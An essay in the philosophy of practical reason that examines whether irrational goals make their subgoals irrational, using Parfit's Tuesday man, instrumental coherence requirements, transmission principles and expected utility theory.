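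Under Richard Brandt's test, a desire is irrational if it would not survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Hubin objects that this counts too many desires as irrational. A man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he dwelt on where tripe comes from, but this doesn't make it irrational for him to eat it. We need to know whether the desire *should* disappear, not just whether it would. Parfit thinks the test counts too few desires as irrational. A person who was "incurably insane" might keep a desire for agony through any amount of calm reflection, and Brandt would then have to call the desire rational.

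Richard Norman argued that some desires give no reason to act because they are unintelligible. His example, borrowed from Elizabeth Anscombe, is someone who wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. Hubin grants that we might not understand such a person, whom he names Scarlet. But we can still understand why she goes looking for mud, even if we don't sympathise with her desire.

Hubin argues against Parfit that a pattern of concern is arbitrary only from some point of view. The fact that a pain is mine and not yours may be arbitrary from the moral point of view, but not from that of my own interests. To show that the man is irrational, Parfit would need a point of view that everyone is rationally required to take. Hubin also thinks it unfair to ask the man for his reasons, because if he could name something special about Tuesdays, his indifference would derive from that and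 would not be basic. Hubin says we should make sure we can give a reason for our own basic concerns before we demand one for his.

Parfit's reply to this last point is that agony hurts. Hubin would presumably say that this is a reason only by a standard the man doesn't share. But Hubin relies on a standard too, since he thinks that people have reason to satisfy their desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the only truth about practical reason were that reasons for ends carry over to means, there would be no reasons to carry over. Followers of Hume therefore need a claim about where reasons start, just as Parfit does, and a sceptic could reject theirs as well. In the end, Hubin relies on the initial plausibility of his view, which he thinks stands until a critic produces a good theory against it, but readers who find the Tuesday man obviously irrational will think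 the view was never very plausible.

Sharon Street defends the man more directly in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that if he really is coherent and fully informed, he need not be mistaken, because a person's reasons for acting depend on what that person values. She thinks such characters are much stranger than a brief description suggests, and that once we imagine them in detail, it is easier to accept that they need not be mistaken.

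Smith argues in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* that someone whose theory is built on desires and coherence can still criticise the man's preference, contrary to what Parfit assumes. On Smith's theory, something is desirable if we would desire it were we fully informed and rational. A fully rational person has and exercises the capacities to form beliefs in response to reasons and to satisfy her desires. These capacities can conflict, as they do in wishful thinking. Smith suggests that they fit together completely only in someone who also has a dominant intrinsic desire to protect both capacities in herself and others, now and in the future. Agony makes it hard to think or act, so such a person would want to avoid future agony on any day of the week. The Tuesday man is therefore not fully rational. Smith admits that the argument needs more support than he gives it there.

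### Booking the operation

Suppose that on Sunday the man has to book an hour-long operation that he wants for his health. On Tuesday the surgeon is free but has no anaesthetic, so the man would be in agony throughout. On Wednesday he could have a general anaesthetic and would feel only mild pain when he woke up. The operation would work equally well on either day, and he books it for Tuesday.

On a simple desire-based theory, he has done the right thing. Both appointments would get him the operation, but only Wednesday's would involve a pain that he now minds. Deliberation wouldn't change this, because he already knows the facts and still prefers Tuesday.

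This verdict could change if the agony had effects on other days. He cares about suffering on Thursday, so if the operation would leave him suffering for the rest of the week, booking Tuesday might be a mistake by his own standards. Hubin allows this sort of criticism. He says a desire to watch the late show every night can be irrational if it interferes with things that matter more to the person. For similar reasons, the Tuesday man might do well to get rid of his indifference. But as long as he has it, Hubin would say, it still counts in favour of booking Tuesday.

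Smith's argument is of limited help here. Most of us object to the Tuesday appointment because it would hurt, whereas the argument rests on a desire to protect the capacities to think and act. An hour of agony would stop the man from doing either properly, but so would an hour under general anaesthetic. Unless the agony did lasting damage, that desire would give him little reason to prefer Wednesday.

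A value-based theorist can say that the man's booking is clearly and strongly contrary to reason. The man knows that one appointment means agony and the other mild pain, and he has nothing to set against this except the day of the week.

It is less clear that the booking *inherits* its irrationality from the preference. The agony is as much a reason against booking Tuesday as against preferring it, whatever led the man to book it. Someone with ordinary concerns who knew about the anaesthetic and booked Tuesday on a whim would be just as foolish. So the goal and the subgoal may be irrational for the same reason, without either being irrational because of the other.

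To find inheritance without this complication, we need a goal that is pointless but harmless. Suppose that Scarlet buys a saucer to put her mud in. If a saucer of mud isn't worth having, then on a value-based theory she has no reason to buy the saucer. But apart from the price, she has little reason not to buy it either. Her purchase lacks support *because* her goal does, so this is a real case of inheritance. But the purchase inherits only a lack of justification, and by Parfit's demanding standard it would be an exaggeration to call it irrational.

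Inheritance can also follow from what a derived desire is. Smith attributes to Hume the view that an instrumental desire has two parts, a means-end belief and a desire for the end. (Chappell described derived desires in much the same way when he discussed the wish to think of a number.) Smith wonders whether a good reason for the belief could justify the whole desire if there is no reason to desire the end. On this view, an irrational goal is part of every subgoal the agent derives from it. The man's desire to book Tuesday would then contain his indifference, and a critic could hardly approve of the desire while condemning part of it.

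On a purely structural view, nothing is wrong with the booking, because it fits the man's beliefs and other attitudes. Nothing is wrong with his preference either, unless he thinks he has no reason to treat Tuesdays differently. Parfit discusses a proposal of this kind by Scanlon, who would call people irrational only when they fail to respond to their own judgements about their reasons. Someone might be mildly relieved that an ordeal has been postponed from this afternoon until next year, while thinking that there is no reason to be relieved. Scanlon's proposal has the odd result that she is irrational but the man who chooses agony is not. Parfit says that Scanlon agrees with him about which of these two people deserves the stronger criticism, so Parfit and Scanlon disagree mainly about how to use the word "irrational".

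### The madman and the button

The *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s example of a madman who wants to start a nuclear war by pressing a button makes the desire-based verdict harder to accept. The encyclopedia distinguishes local from global coherence. A man who cares most about his health may intend, out of habit, to have a cigarette, and so intend to light up. His intention to light up is locally coherent because it fits his intention to smoke, but it is globally incoherent because it doesn't fit what he wants overall. A desire-based theorist can therefore tell him not to light up. The same objection doesn't apply to the madman, because he has no stronger desire that the war would frustrate. On a desire-based theory, he ought to intend to press the button.

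Many people would take this as a refutation of the theory. A desire-based theorist could reply that "ought" here means only what it means in advice about how to get what one wants. Hubin describes how such advice works: if a friend wants only to make money and is about to invest in a company whose shares will crash, we accept her aim, correct her beliefs and tell her to put her money elsewhere. A well-informed adviser who accepted the madman's aim would likewise tell him which button to press. No decent person would give that advice, but this may show only that we have strong reasons to stop the madman, who may have no reason to stop himself.

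Value-based theorists may condemn the madman more or less strongly, depending on what they count as worth achieving. As Parfit notes, some think that we have most reason to want whatever would be best impartially, whereas others allow people to give priority to themselves and those they love. If the madman were safe himself and loved no one, the second group would have less to say against him, at least if they set morality aside. The Tuesday man is a better test of whether a goal can be irrational, because the agony he chooses is his own.

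### Can Parfit treat goals and beliefs differently?

Parfit denies that the smoker's irrational belief makes his desire to smoke irrational. Can he still say that the Tuesday man's irrational preference makes the booking irrational?

*Rationality and Reasons* supports both answers. On a value-based theory, Parfit says, we have an instrumental reason to want something if it is a means to something else that we have reason to want. Every such reason depends on a further one, until we reach something worth wanting for its own sake. But his test for a rational instrumental desire, the one the smoker passes, mentions only "some aim", without saying that the aim must be good. Taken literally, this makes the booking rational. The smoker's case doesn't show whether Parfit needs the aim to be good, because health is worth having and so the desire to smoke passes either way.

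Other parts of the paper count against the literal reading. The man has an apparent reason to prefer Tuesday only if he has a belief that, if true, would make Tuesday the better appointment. He favours Tuesday because his pain will then come on a Tuesday, which is true but doesn't make the appointment better. Parfit also holds that what we have reason to want and what it is rational for us to want can differ only if we are ignorant or mistaken about the facts. The man is neither ignorant nor mistaken, and he has decisive reason to book Wednesday, so by Parfit's own account it should be irrational for him to book Tuesday. Parfit would do better to require an aim that would be worth achieving if the agent's beliefs about the facts were true.

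With that amendment he can condemn the booking and still defend the smoker, and he has a principled reason to treat them differently. The smoker fails to respond to reasons for belief, while the Tuesday man fails to respond to the awfulness of agony, which is a reason for desire and counts as directly against the booking as against the preference.

But this makes one of Parfit's arguments about the smoker look weaker. Parfit said it would be misleading to call smoking practically irrational when the man's only mistake was in his belief. The Tuesday man also seems to make only one mistake, in his preference, and he proceeds sensibly from there. If his booking is still irrational, then a mistake at the start can make a well-derived subgoal irrational, and Chappell could ask why mistakes in belief should be different. Parfit could answer that the Tuesday man makes his mistake twice, because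 he disregards the agony both when he forms his preference and when he books, whereas the smoker doesn't believe there is any harm to disregard. This is a good answer, but it explains what is wrong with the booking without appealing to inheritance.

### Efficient pursuit of a goal, whatever its merit

Even someone who condemns the booking can see that the man went about it sensibly. There is a name for what he gets right. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses the term "conditional rationality", which he takes from work by Chu and colleagues, for the efficient pursuit of goals that agents set themselves. He wants to explain how people come up with new goals and whether artificial systems could do the same. In his model, an agent first selects a goal state *g*. It then receives a reward *R* that depends on whether its current state *s* is the goal:

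*R*(*s*) = 1 if *s* = *g*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent values a course of action by its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, so reaching the goal sooner is better. But a route is efficient or inefficient only once the agent has settled on *g*.

Gershman illustrates this with an experiment by Chu and Schulz on four- and five-year-olds. The experimenters put a box of stickers on the floor at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. Every child walked straight to the box when told to get the stickers, but most walked along the spiral when told to play. Following the spiral was a slow way to get stickers, but it was an efficient way to achieve the different goal the children now had.

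Walking round a spiral is harmless, but Gershman applies the same idea to addiction. People who go from doctor to doctor until one prescribes them a drug can be very good at getting what they want. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* has a similar case. A woman knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss, but instead she intends to poison the office coffee because she thinks this is the only way to kill him. She is doing something terrible that she believes she ought not to do, yet she seems to satisfy *some* requirement when she settles on the means.

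A derivation can be conditionally rational whether or not its goal is rational. Gershman traces the idea to Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. A desire-based theorist judges the Tuesday man's booking only by whether it serves his present desires as a whole. A value-based theorist will agree that he booked efficiently but still think he should have booked Wednesday.

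## Must an agent with an irrational goal take the means to it?

Suppose the Tuesday man has not booked his operation yet. He intends to have it on Tuesday, without anaesthetic, and he believes he will get that appointment only if he decides now to phone the surgeon, whose office closes in ten minutes. He knows all this but doesn't decide to phone. He will therefore avoid an hour of agony, but he also seems irrational in a way that he wouldn't be if he phoned. Does that mean he ought to phone?

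### Intending the end without the means

The man is instrumentally incoherent. An agent is incoherent in this way if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. A looser definition would count some coherent agents as incoherent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example for each part. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly because she would rather go by sea, so the means has to be necessary. A dentist may believe that she can't pull a tooth without causing pain, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends to cause pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new student who intends to get a doctorate doesn't have to intend yet to submit the final paperwork, provided she trusts herself to do so when the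 time comes.

Joseph Raz gives a harder example in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005). A smoker intends to quit. His gradual plans have failed, and he now believes the only way is to stop completely. He is still smoking while he works up the resolve. Raz doesn't think this man is irrational, at least not yet. The smoker doesn't seem irrational under the strict definition either, since he doesn't believe he has to form the intention this minute. Most people with unfinished plans are in a similar position, so true instrumental incoherence may be rare.

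Belief without certainty causes another problem. Suppose a woman believes that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she won't do, but she thinks there is a tiny chance of making it by bicycle. It may be reasonable for her to keep trying to arrive on time. One could answer that she then aims to arrive on time but no longer strictly intends to.

### Narrow and wide scope

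Most philosophers agree that an instrumentally incoherent agent violates some requirement, but they disagree about what it is. If E is the end and M is the means, there are two ways to write it:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, you intend M.

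The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let I(E) mean that you intend E, let B stand for the means-end belief, and let R(...) mean that rationality requires whatever is in the brackets:

- Narrow scope: (I(E) and B) → R(I(M))
- Wide scope: R((I(E) and B) → I(M))

In the first formula, R applies only to intending the means, so if an agent intends E and has the belief, rationality requires her to intend M. In the second, R applies to the whole conditional, which is true if its first part is false or its second part is true. She can therefore comply by intending M, giving up E, or giving up the belief, and it doesn't follow that rationality requires any particular one of these.

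An agent who violates either requirement also violates the other, so the Tuesday man is irrational under both. The requirements differ in what he must do about it.

### The ruler and his rival

The choice matters most when the end is evil or irrational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Under the narrow-scope requirement, rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival. If we ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend the murder because he intends to stay in power.

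Philosophers call this result "bootstrapping", because the agent seems to create a justification out of attitudes that have none. Way gives the milder example of a student who intends to pass a class and believes she has to cheat on the exam. Irrational beliefs can produce the same result. If the credulous smoker intends to protect his health and believes he will do so only if he intends to smoke, he ought to intend to smoke. This is almost the opposite of inheritance, since a bad goal or belief would give the subgoal a justification it would otherwise lack.

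One might defend the narrow-scope requirement on the grounds that it lapses once the agent gives up the end, but the agent can escape it this way only by disobeying it. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay considers a man whose end is to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and who then realises he could get one only by stealing it. The reasonable thing is to forget about the ring. But Finlay points out that in doing so the man disobeys the command to steal one, so the requirement doesn't really allow him to change his mind.

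The wide-scope requirement avoids all this. Even if the ruler ought to comply with it, it follows only that he ought to do at least one of three things: intend the murder, give up his intention to stay in power, or stop believing that the murder is necessary. He would be coherent if he gave up his ambition.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip trace this strategy to Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983), which argued against the view that all reasons depend on the agent's desires or ends. One argument for that view is that it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends, so a person who fails to do so must be ignoring a reason, and the ends must have supplied that reason. In an example adapted from Darwall's, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that she must use a cleaver to do so. If she doesn't intend to use one, she is certainly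 irrational. Darwall replied that incoherence doesn't have to be a failure to respond to a reason, so Jo's incoherence doesn't show that she has any reason to use the cleaver.

Philosophers who prefer the narrow-scope requirement can also weaken the "ought". Schroeder interprets it subjectively, as when we say that someone who reasonably but falsely believes her glass contains gin ought to take a sip. This analogy looks less convincing for the ruler, because the murder could be a bad idea even if all his beliefs about staying in power were true. Finlay later proposed a purely instrumental sense, in which "the ruler ought to kill his rival" means roughly that he won't stay in power otherwise. One can accept that claim without endorsing the murder, but as Way points out, Finlay must still explain why failing to take the means is irrational.

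### Three objections to the wide-scope requirement

If the ruler can give up neither his ambition nor his belief that only murder will preserve his power, he can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending the murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* credits this objection to Kieran Setiya, who drew on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan. If the ruler ought to be coherent, and we ought to take any necessary means to doing what we ought, he ought to intend the murder after all.

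Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. A man who can't revise his ambition isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there. Bratman accepts that the ruler would still be irrational if he didn't intend the murder, but would have no reason to avoid this irrationality. John Brunero objects that a ruler who doesn't know his ambition is fixed might deliberate carefully and decide on murder, and would seem to be governing himself in doing so. It may be better to deny that an "ought" always passes to the necessary means, a principle that is doubtful for other reasons.

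Raz (2005) raises the second objection in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. He agrees that the wide-scope requirement doesn't imply that the ruler ought to intend the murder, but he thinks it still implies that the ruler has *a reason* to. According to Raz, if we have a reason to bring about at least one of several things, we have a reason to bring about each of them, because any one would satisfy the original reason. The ruler has a reason to do at least one of giving up his ambition, giving up his belief or intending the murder. Intending the murder would satisfy that reason, so on this view he has a reason to intend it.

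John Broome answered with a counterexample. Suppose you have a reason not to be hungry this afternoon. You could eat the lunch in front of you or kill yourself, but surely you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Raz's reply is that you do have one. It only sounds wrong to mention it because we normally talk about reasons when they have some weight. (He also observes that killing yourself isn't really a way of not being hungry, which presupposes being alive, but he admits that this won't help with killing one's aunt to get the bus fare home.)

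As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this reply also helps Raz's opponents. If we can accept a negligible reason to kill ourselves before lunch, we can also accept one for the ruler to intend the murder. Raz could answer that the bus fare and the full stomach are at least worth having, whereas the ruler's reason would come only from his own bad attitudes. But his opponents say the ruler's reason comes from the value of coherence. Raz's objection therefore depends on whether coherence has value, which he needs to settle separately.

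The third objection is that the wide-scope requirement doesn't distinguish between the three ways to satisfy it, though they aren't equally good. It seems less rational for the ruler to abandon his means-end belief than to intend the means or give up the end, and giving up the end may look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

A defender can say that the requirement excludes only a combination of attitudes, and that which attitude the agent should give up depends on other standards. If the ruler has excellent evidence that only murder will keep him in power, that evidence makes it irrational for him to drop the belief.

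This reply is especially good when the goal or belief is itself irrational. The Tuesday man should give up his end, and the credulous smoker should give up his belief. A rule that favoured the same solution for everybody would be wrong for at least one of them. Raz, following Nomy Arpaly, adds that a person's reluctance to take the means can be evidence that she has good reason to abandon the end. If so, the Tuesday man's failure to pick up the phone may be sensible.

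### How reasons pass from ends to means

Some philosophers begin with the merits of the end. Christine Korsgaard and Raz both defend versions of a transmission principle, which states when a reason for an end is also a reason for a means to it. In the simplest version, if you ought to achieve an end and a certain means is necessary for it, you ought to take that means. The ruler ought not to stay in power if that requires murder, so this principle doesn't imply that he ought to kill anyone.

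The details are difficult. A principle might pass on an "ought", a reason as strong as the reason for the end, or merely some reason. It might also apply to means that are necessary for the end or to means that are sufficient for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia has an awkward case for every combination:

| What passes to the means | Awkward case for necessary means | Awkward case for sufficient means |
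|---|---|---|
| An "ought" | Professor Procrastinate | The flight to Alaska |
| An equally strong reason | Professor Procrastinate; the stubborn don | Suicide to avoid hunger; the second drug |
| Some reason | The stubborn don | Suicide to avoid hunger; the second drug |

The simplest example is a flight to Alaska. Someone ought to take a job there and could either fly or travel free on a merchant ship, but the flight costs more than she would earn. She ought not to fly, even though flying would get her to Alaska.

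In the second drug case, a doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. If she also gave him Drug 2, it would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug that would also relieve the pain. Drug 2 would help cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, however cheap it is.

Changes to college policy need unanimous approval, and the stubborn don, an old fellow of the college, blocks every improvement. The only way to improve the policy is to kill him. Many people would deny that this gives his colleagues even a weak reason to kill him. The case doesn't refute the principle about "ought", because the need for a murder is a strong reason against improving the policy. The colleagues therefore ought not to improve it, so the principle doesn't imply that they ought to kill him.

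The case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986, is more troublesome. An editor asks him to review a book. He ought to review it, and to do so he must first accept the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so it seems he ought to decline. Professor Dispatch, who is in the same situation except that he would very probably write the review, ought to accept. So even a strictly necessary means may have less support than the end if taking it probably won't lead to the end.

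Kiesewetter replies that this verdict leads to conflicting obligations. Jackson and Pargetter think that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline, but he can't do both. Anyone who believes that people can always do everything they ought to do must therefore reject one of these claims, and could reject the claim that he ought to decline. Applying a principle more than once causes further trouble, since a means to one part of an end may prevent the rest of it.

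Raz's own version, which he calls the facilitative principle, is weaker than most of these. If we have a reason for an action that no competing reason defeats, then we have a reason to carry out any one of the possible plans that would help us do it. This holds even if the action is not one of our ends. Raz imagines a woman, Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She plainly has a reason to feed the child, and it would be strange to deny that she has a reason to buy the food.

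The would-be murderer, the reverse of Annabel, has an end, but according to Raz he can't create a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill someone. On a transmission principle, the means get their support from whatever supports the end, so an unsupported end has no support to pass on. This explains why Scarlet's pointless wish for a saucer of mud gave her no support for buying the saucer. The principle doesn't determine which ends have support, so a desire-based theorist could accept it and still hold that the Tuesday man's odd preference gives him a reason to phone.

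But transmission can't explain what is wrong with people who fail to take the means to ends they shouldn't have. Way mentions a man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. He still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means. Transmission of an "ought" also can't explain the pressure to take the means to ends that are merely permissible. Suppose I could go to the beach or the mountains. It isn't true that I ought to go to the beach, but I would be irrational if I chose it and took no steps to get there. A transmission principle is about whether the means is worth taking, so we need a separate account of why incoherence is a fault.

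### Why be coherent?

The wide-scope requirement describes the fault, but that doesn't show that we have a reason to avoid it. Such a reason would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, which is odd because reasons for belief seem to be of a different kind from reasons for intention. Showing that a *tendency* to be coherent is useful isn't enough either, because a useful tendency may do no good on a particular occasion.

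Way suggests that an agent who intends an end without intending the means wastes effort, for example by tracking progress she won't make. This seems right, but the Tuesday man could waste a great deal of effort before the waste mattered as much as an hour of agony. Worsnip proposes that we have reasons to structure our deliberation so that incoherent combinations are off-limits. He thinks this way of deliberating is fitting and needs no further benefit to justify it.

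Raz thinks there is no such reason. He describes a woman who has decided to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but doesn't intend to make one. Something has clearly gone wrong. Raz thinks her capacity to respond to reasons as she sees them is malfunctioning. He calls this an "executive defect", and she has it even if she is better off without the car.

Raz also denies that she then has a reason to repair the defect by making an offer or giving up the car. He compares her with someone who has contradictory beliefs. At least one of those beliefs must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which, and suspending all of them may mean giving up too much. Philosophers rightly go on believing the plausible premises of some logical paradoxes even though the premises can't all be true. So Raz thinks that incoherence by itself gives us no reason to change anything.

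The usual complaint is that this makes irrationality too much like bad eyesight. If we tell the woman that she is being irrational about the car, we mean that one of her capacities is working poorly, but we also think she should do something about it.

Niko Kolodny tries to explain that impression without accepting that she should. He thinks some rational requirements are narrow in scope and govern the process of moving from one attitude to another. In *State or process requirements?* (2007), he argues that if we had reasons to comply with such requirements, bootstrapping would follow, and he concludes that we have no such reasons. On what he calls the transparency account, when we tell someone that rationality requires something of her, we are pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do. If the ruler thinks he has decisive reason to intend the murder, he will feel that he must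 intend it, but he may be wrong about his reasons.

Instrumental incoherence takes longer to explain, because an incoherent agent may have no view about what she should change. The suggestion is that she can tell that some particular change is called for, so she ought to work out which one, and rationality then requires her to follow her conclusion. The woman who intended to poison the office coffee is a problem for this account, because she seemed to satisfy some requirement while defying her own judgement. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues more generally that the transparency account fails and that rationality has a genuine normative role.

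One can also do without a special reason for coherence by saying that an incoherent agent always has some attitude that her reasons don't support. This fits the Tuesday man well, since a value-based theorist can say that his mistake is simply intending to have the operation on Tuesday. But critics describe cases in which every attitude seems permissible. Suppose your evidence shows that you must get on your bicycle to go to the supermarket, and your reasons permit you to go but don't require it. Then it is permissible to believe that you need the bicycle and to intend to go, and it also seems permissible not to intend to get on the bicycle. Yet you can't reasonably do all three at once.

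Brunero, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry with Kolodny, defends a more direct explanation in a 2020 book. If you intend to go to the supermarket and believe you will get there only if you intend to cycle, but you don't intend to cycle, then either your belief is false or your intention will fail. The same is true of the ruler, which is an advantage of the explanation, since his incoherence seems to be the same fault as the shopper's.

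Brunero's later explanation also avoids a problem with an older proposal. R. Jay Wallace had argued that instrumentally incoherent agents have inconsistent beliefs: they believe that the end is possible, that it is possible only if they intend the means, and that they don't intend the means. In *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency* (2005), Brunero objected that a person may not notice that an intention is missing. Suppose Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study, but it slips her mind and she never forms the intention to study. She doesn't believe that she lacks this intention, so her beliefs are consistent, but she is still incoherent. On the later explanation, her failure to notice doesn't matter, because her intention to pass will fail either way.

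But it isn't always bad for an intention to fail, and we should hope that the ruler's does. The impossibility of joint success explains why incoherence is a defect in an agent who has intentions. We would need a further argument to show that the ruler has any reason to avoid incoherence.

Finlay and Sylvan are more radical sceptics. Finlay thinks that a genuine command of reason must be possible to disobey and so obviously legitimate that nobody could intelligibly challenge it, and he argues that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, accepts that attitudes can fit together well or badly but denies that means-end relations explain this. If I knock on your door out of respect for your privacy, I do it because knocking is part of respecting your privacy, not because it will produce more privacy. Sylvan thinks that much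 supposedly instrumental reasoning is like this, and that an intention's rationality depends on how it expresses what the agent values. If so, we would have to ask the same question about irrational values that we have been asking about irrational goals.

### If the Tuesday man phones

The man now has nine minutes left. If the narrow-scope requirement is true and yields a real "ought", his indifference to Tuesdays has made it the case that he ought to intend to phone, which is hard to believe. On the wide-scope requirement, he could instead give up the Tuesday appointment and ask for Wednesday, which would leave him just as coherent and much more comfortable. Raz would say that the man is malfunctioning but that this gives him no reason to phone. Kolodny could agree that it gives him no reason, and add that the man may feel he must phone because he thinks he has good reason to.

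Suppose he phones. He is no longer incoherent, so no coherence requirement gives us grounds to object to his new intention. But if he has no reason to prefer Tuesday, a transmission principle gives him no reason to phone for a Tuesday appointment either. Like Scarlet's purchase, his intention inherits his goal's lack of support but no incoherence.

He can therefore become more rational in one respect by doing something he has less reason to do. If he had forgotten about the phone until the office closed, he would have been less coherent for ten minutes but would have avoided an hour of agony.

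## What does expected utility theory say about choices computed from bad inputs?

The Tuesday man knew what each appointment would involve, but most people have to choose means without knowing whether those means will work. Expected utility theory covers such choices by assigning numbers to how likely an agent thinks each outcome is and how much she values it. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, describe the simple idea behind the theory as that people act rationally insofar as they act effectively to achieve their ends, given their beliefs.

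### How an error enters the calculation

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table, with a row for each act, a column for each state the world might be in, and an outcome in every box. Johanna Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to live on a boat. Whether the boat is seaworthy is outside her control, but it affects what she should do, because life on an unseaworthy boat means storm damage. The textbook chapter *Why MEU?* (the letters stand for "maximise expected utility") gives the expected utility of an act *A* as:

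EU(*A*) = U(*O*₁) × Cr(*S*₁) + … + U(*O*ₙ) × Cr(*S*ₙ)

Here *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the possible states, exactly one of which is actual. *O*₁ is the outcome of doing *A* if *S*₁ is actual, and so on. Cr(*S*₁) is the agent's credence in *S*₁, and U(*O*₁) is the utility of *O*₁, a number representing how much she values it.

The formula assumes that the act doesn't affect which state is actual. For example, moving onto a boat doesn't affect whether it is seaworthy. But the credulous smoker thinks that smoking affects his health, so for him we have to replace Cr(*S*₁) with his credence in *S*₁ on the supposition that he does *A*.

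The textbook distinguishes the utilities an agent assigns to what she ultimately cares about from the utilities of everything else, which are averages of those utilities. This is a mathematical version of the difference between base goals and derived subgoals. Smoking has no independent value for the smoker. We calculate its value from his credences and the values he places on health and illness, so a mistake in any of these numbers can change the value of the subgoal.

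To put invented numbers on his choice, suppose health is worth 100 to him and illness 0. His credence that he will be healthy is 0.8 if he smokes and 0.6 if he doesn't, but his evidence supports credences of 0.5 and 0.7.

| Credences used | Smoking | Not smoking | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker's own | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 | Smoking |
| Those his evidence supports | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 | Not smoking |

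The arithmetic is correct in both rows and the utilities are the same, but the advice reverses. (His credences of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to more than 1, but this isn't a mistake, because they are credences in health on two different suppositions.)

Whether smoking maximises the smoker's expected utility therefore depends on whose credences we use. Parfit's verdict on him fits the first row. The second row fits Comesaña's claim that the rational option is the best one given the credences the evidence supports. The formula is the same in both rows, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

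Utilities can be wrong too, if there is such a thing as a wrong utility. Suppose the Tuesday man's operation is worth 100 and the mild pain on Wednesday would reduce this to 95. He doesn't mind agony on a Tuesday, so the Tuesday appointment keeps the full 100 and he books it. If he minded the agony as other people do, it might take off 60, leaving Tuesday with only 40. He is certain of the outcome either way, so his credences don't explain the difference.

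It is harder to say what is wrong with the man's 100 for the Tuesday appointment than with the smoker's 0.8. In *"Utility"* (1991), Broome complained that people use "utility" to mean both how good something is and a number that represents a person's preferences. He thought they should use it only in the second sense. In that sense 100 is correct, because it represents what the man prefers. A critic then has to say that the preference itself is bad, and needs something like Parfit's value-based theory to explain why.

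### What the axioms require

Someone might ask why a rational person should average utilities at all, rather than, say, avoid the worst possible outcome. The usual answer begins with axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries whose probabilities are known. *Why MEU?* lists their axioms under these names:

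- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B in her eyes.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a lottery that gives A with some probability and otherwise C at least as much as one that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C.
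- Reduction: she cares about the overall probabilities of the prizes and not about how many stages the lottery has.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses between lotteries as if she were maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory starts from preferences between acts, each of which leads to an outcome in every state, rather than from known probabilities. Savage showed that if these preferences satisfy his axioms, we can represent the agent as having credences and utilities and maximising expected utility with them.

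Results of this kind are called representation theorems. Elliott stresses in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that they pick out one set of credences and utilities only if we assume that the agent follows a particular rule, such as maximising expected utility. (Whether an observer can infer a person's real beliefs and desires from her choices is a further problem.) Even with that assumption, the zero point and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. We could give the smoker's health a utility of 200 and his illness 100 without changing what he wants.

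The axioms rule out certain combinations of preferences, but they don't determine which coherent combination a person should have. The smoker satisfies them with his own credences, and he would also satisfy them with the credences his evidence supports. The madman who wants a nuclear war can satisfy them too. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, call this a minimal account of rationality, because it sets aside what people should desire and what it is reasonable to believe in their situation. *Bounded Rationality*, a later chapter of the textbook, likewise allows different versions of the model to differ on whether some basic desires are irrational.

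### Subjective Bayesians and the evidence

Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and that she updates them by conditionalisation. When she learns something, her new credence in a hypothesis should equal her old credence in it conditional on what she has learned. Subjective Bayesians add few or no further requirements.

This gives a subjective Bayesian some grounds for criticising the smoker. If his earlier credences committed him to taking medical studies seriously, he should have done so when they came out. But his earlier credences may already have been odd. Imagine two people who start with a credence of 0.5 that smoking protects health and 0.5 that it harms health, and who then read that smokers die younger. The first thinks such reports would be nine times as likely if smoking were harmful, so her credence that it is protective falls to 0.1. The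 second thinks that doctors are hiding the benefits of tobacco, and that such reports would be twice as likely if smoking were protective, so his credence rises to about 0.67. Both have conditionalised correctly, and the laws of probability don't favour her initial conditional credences over his.

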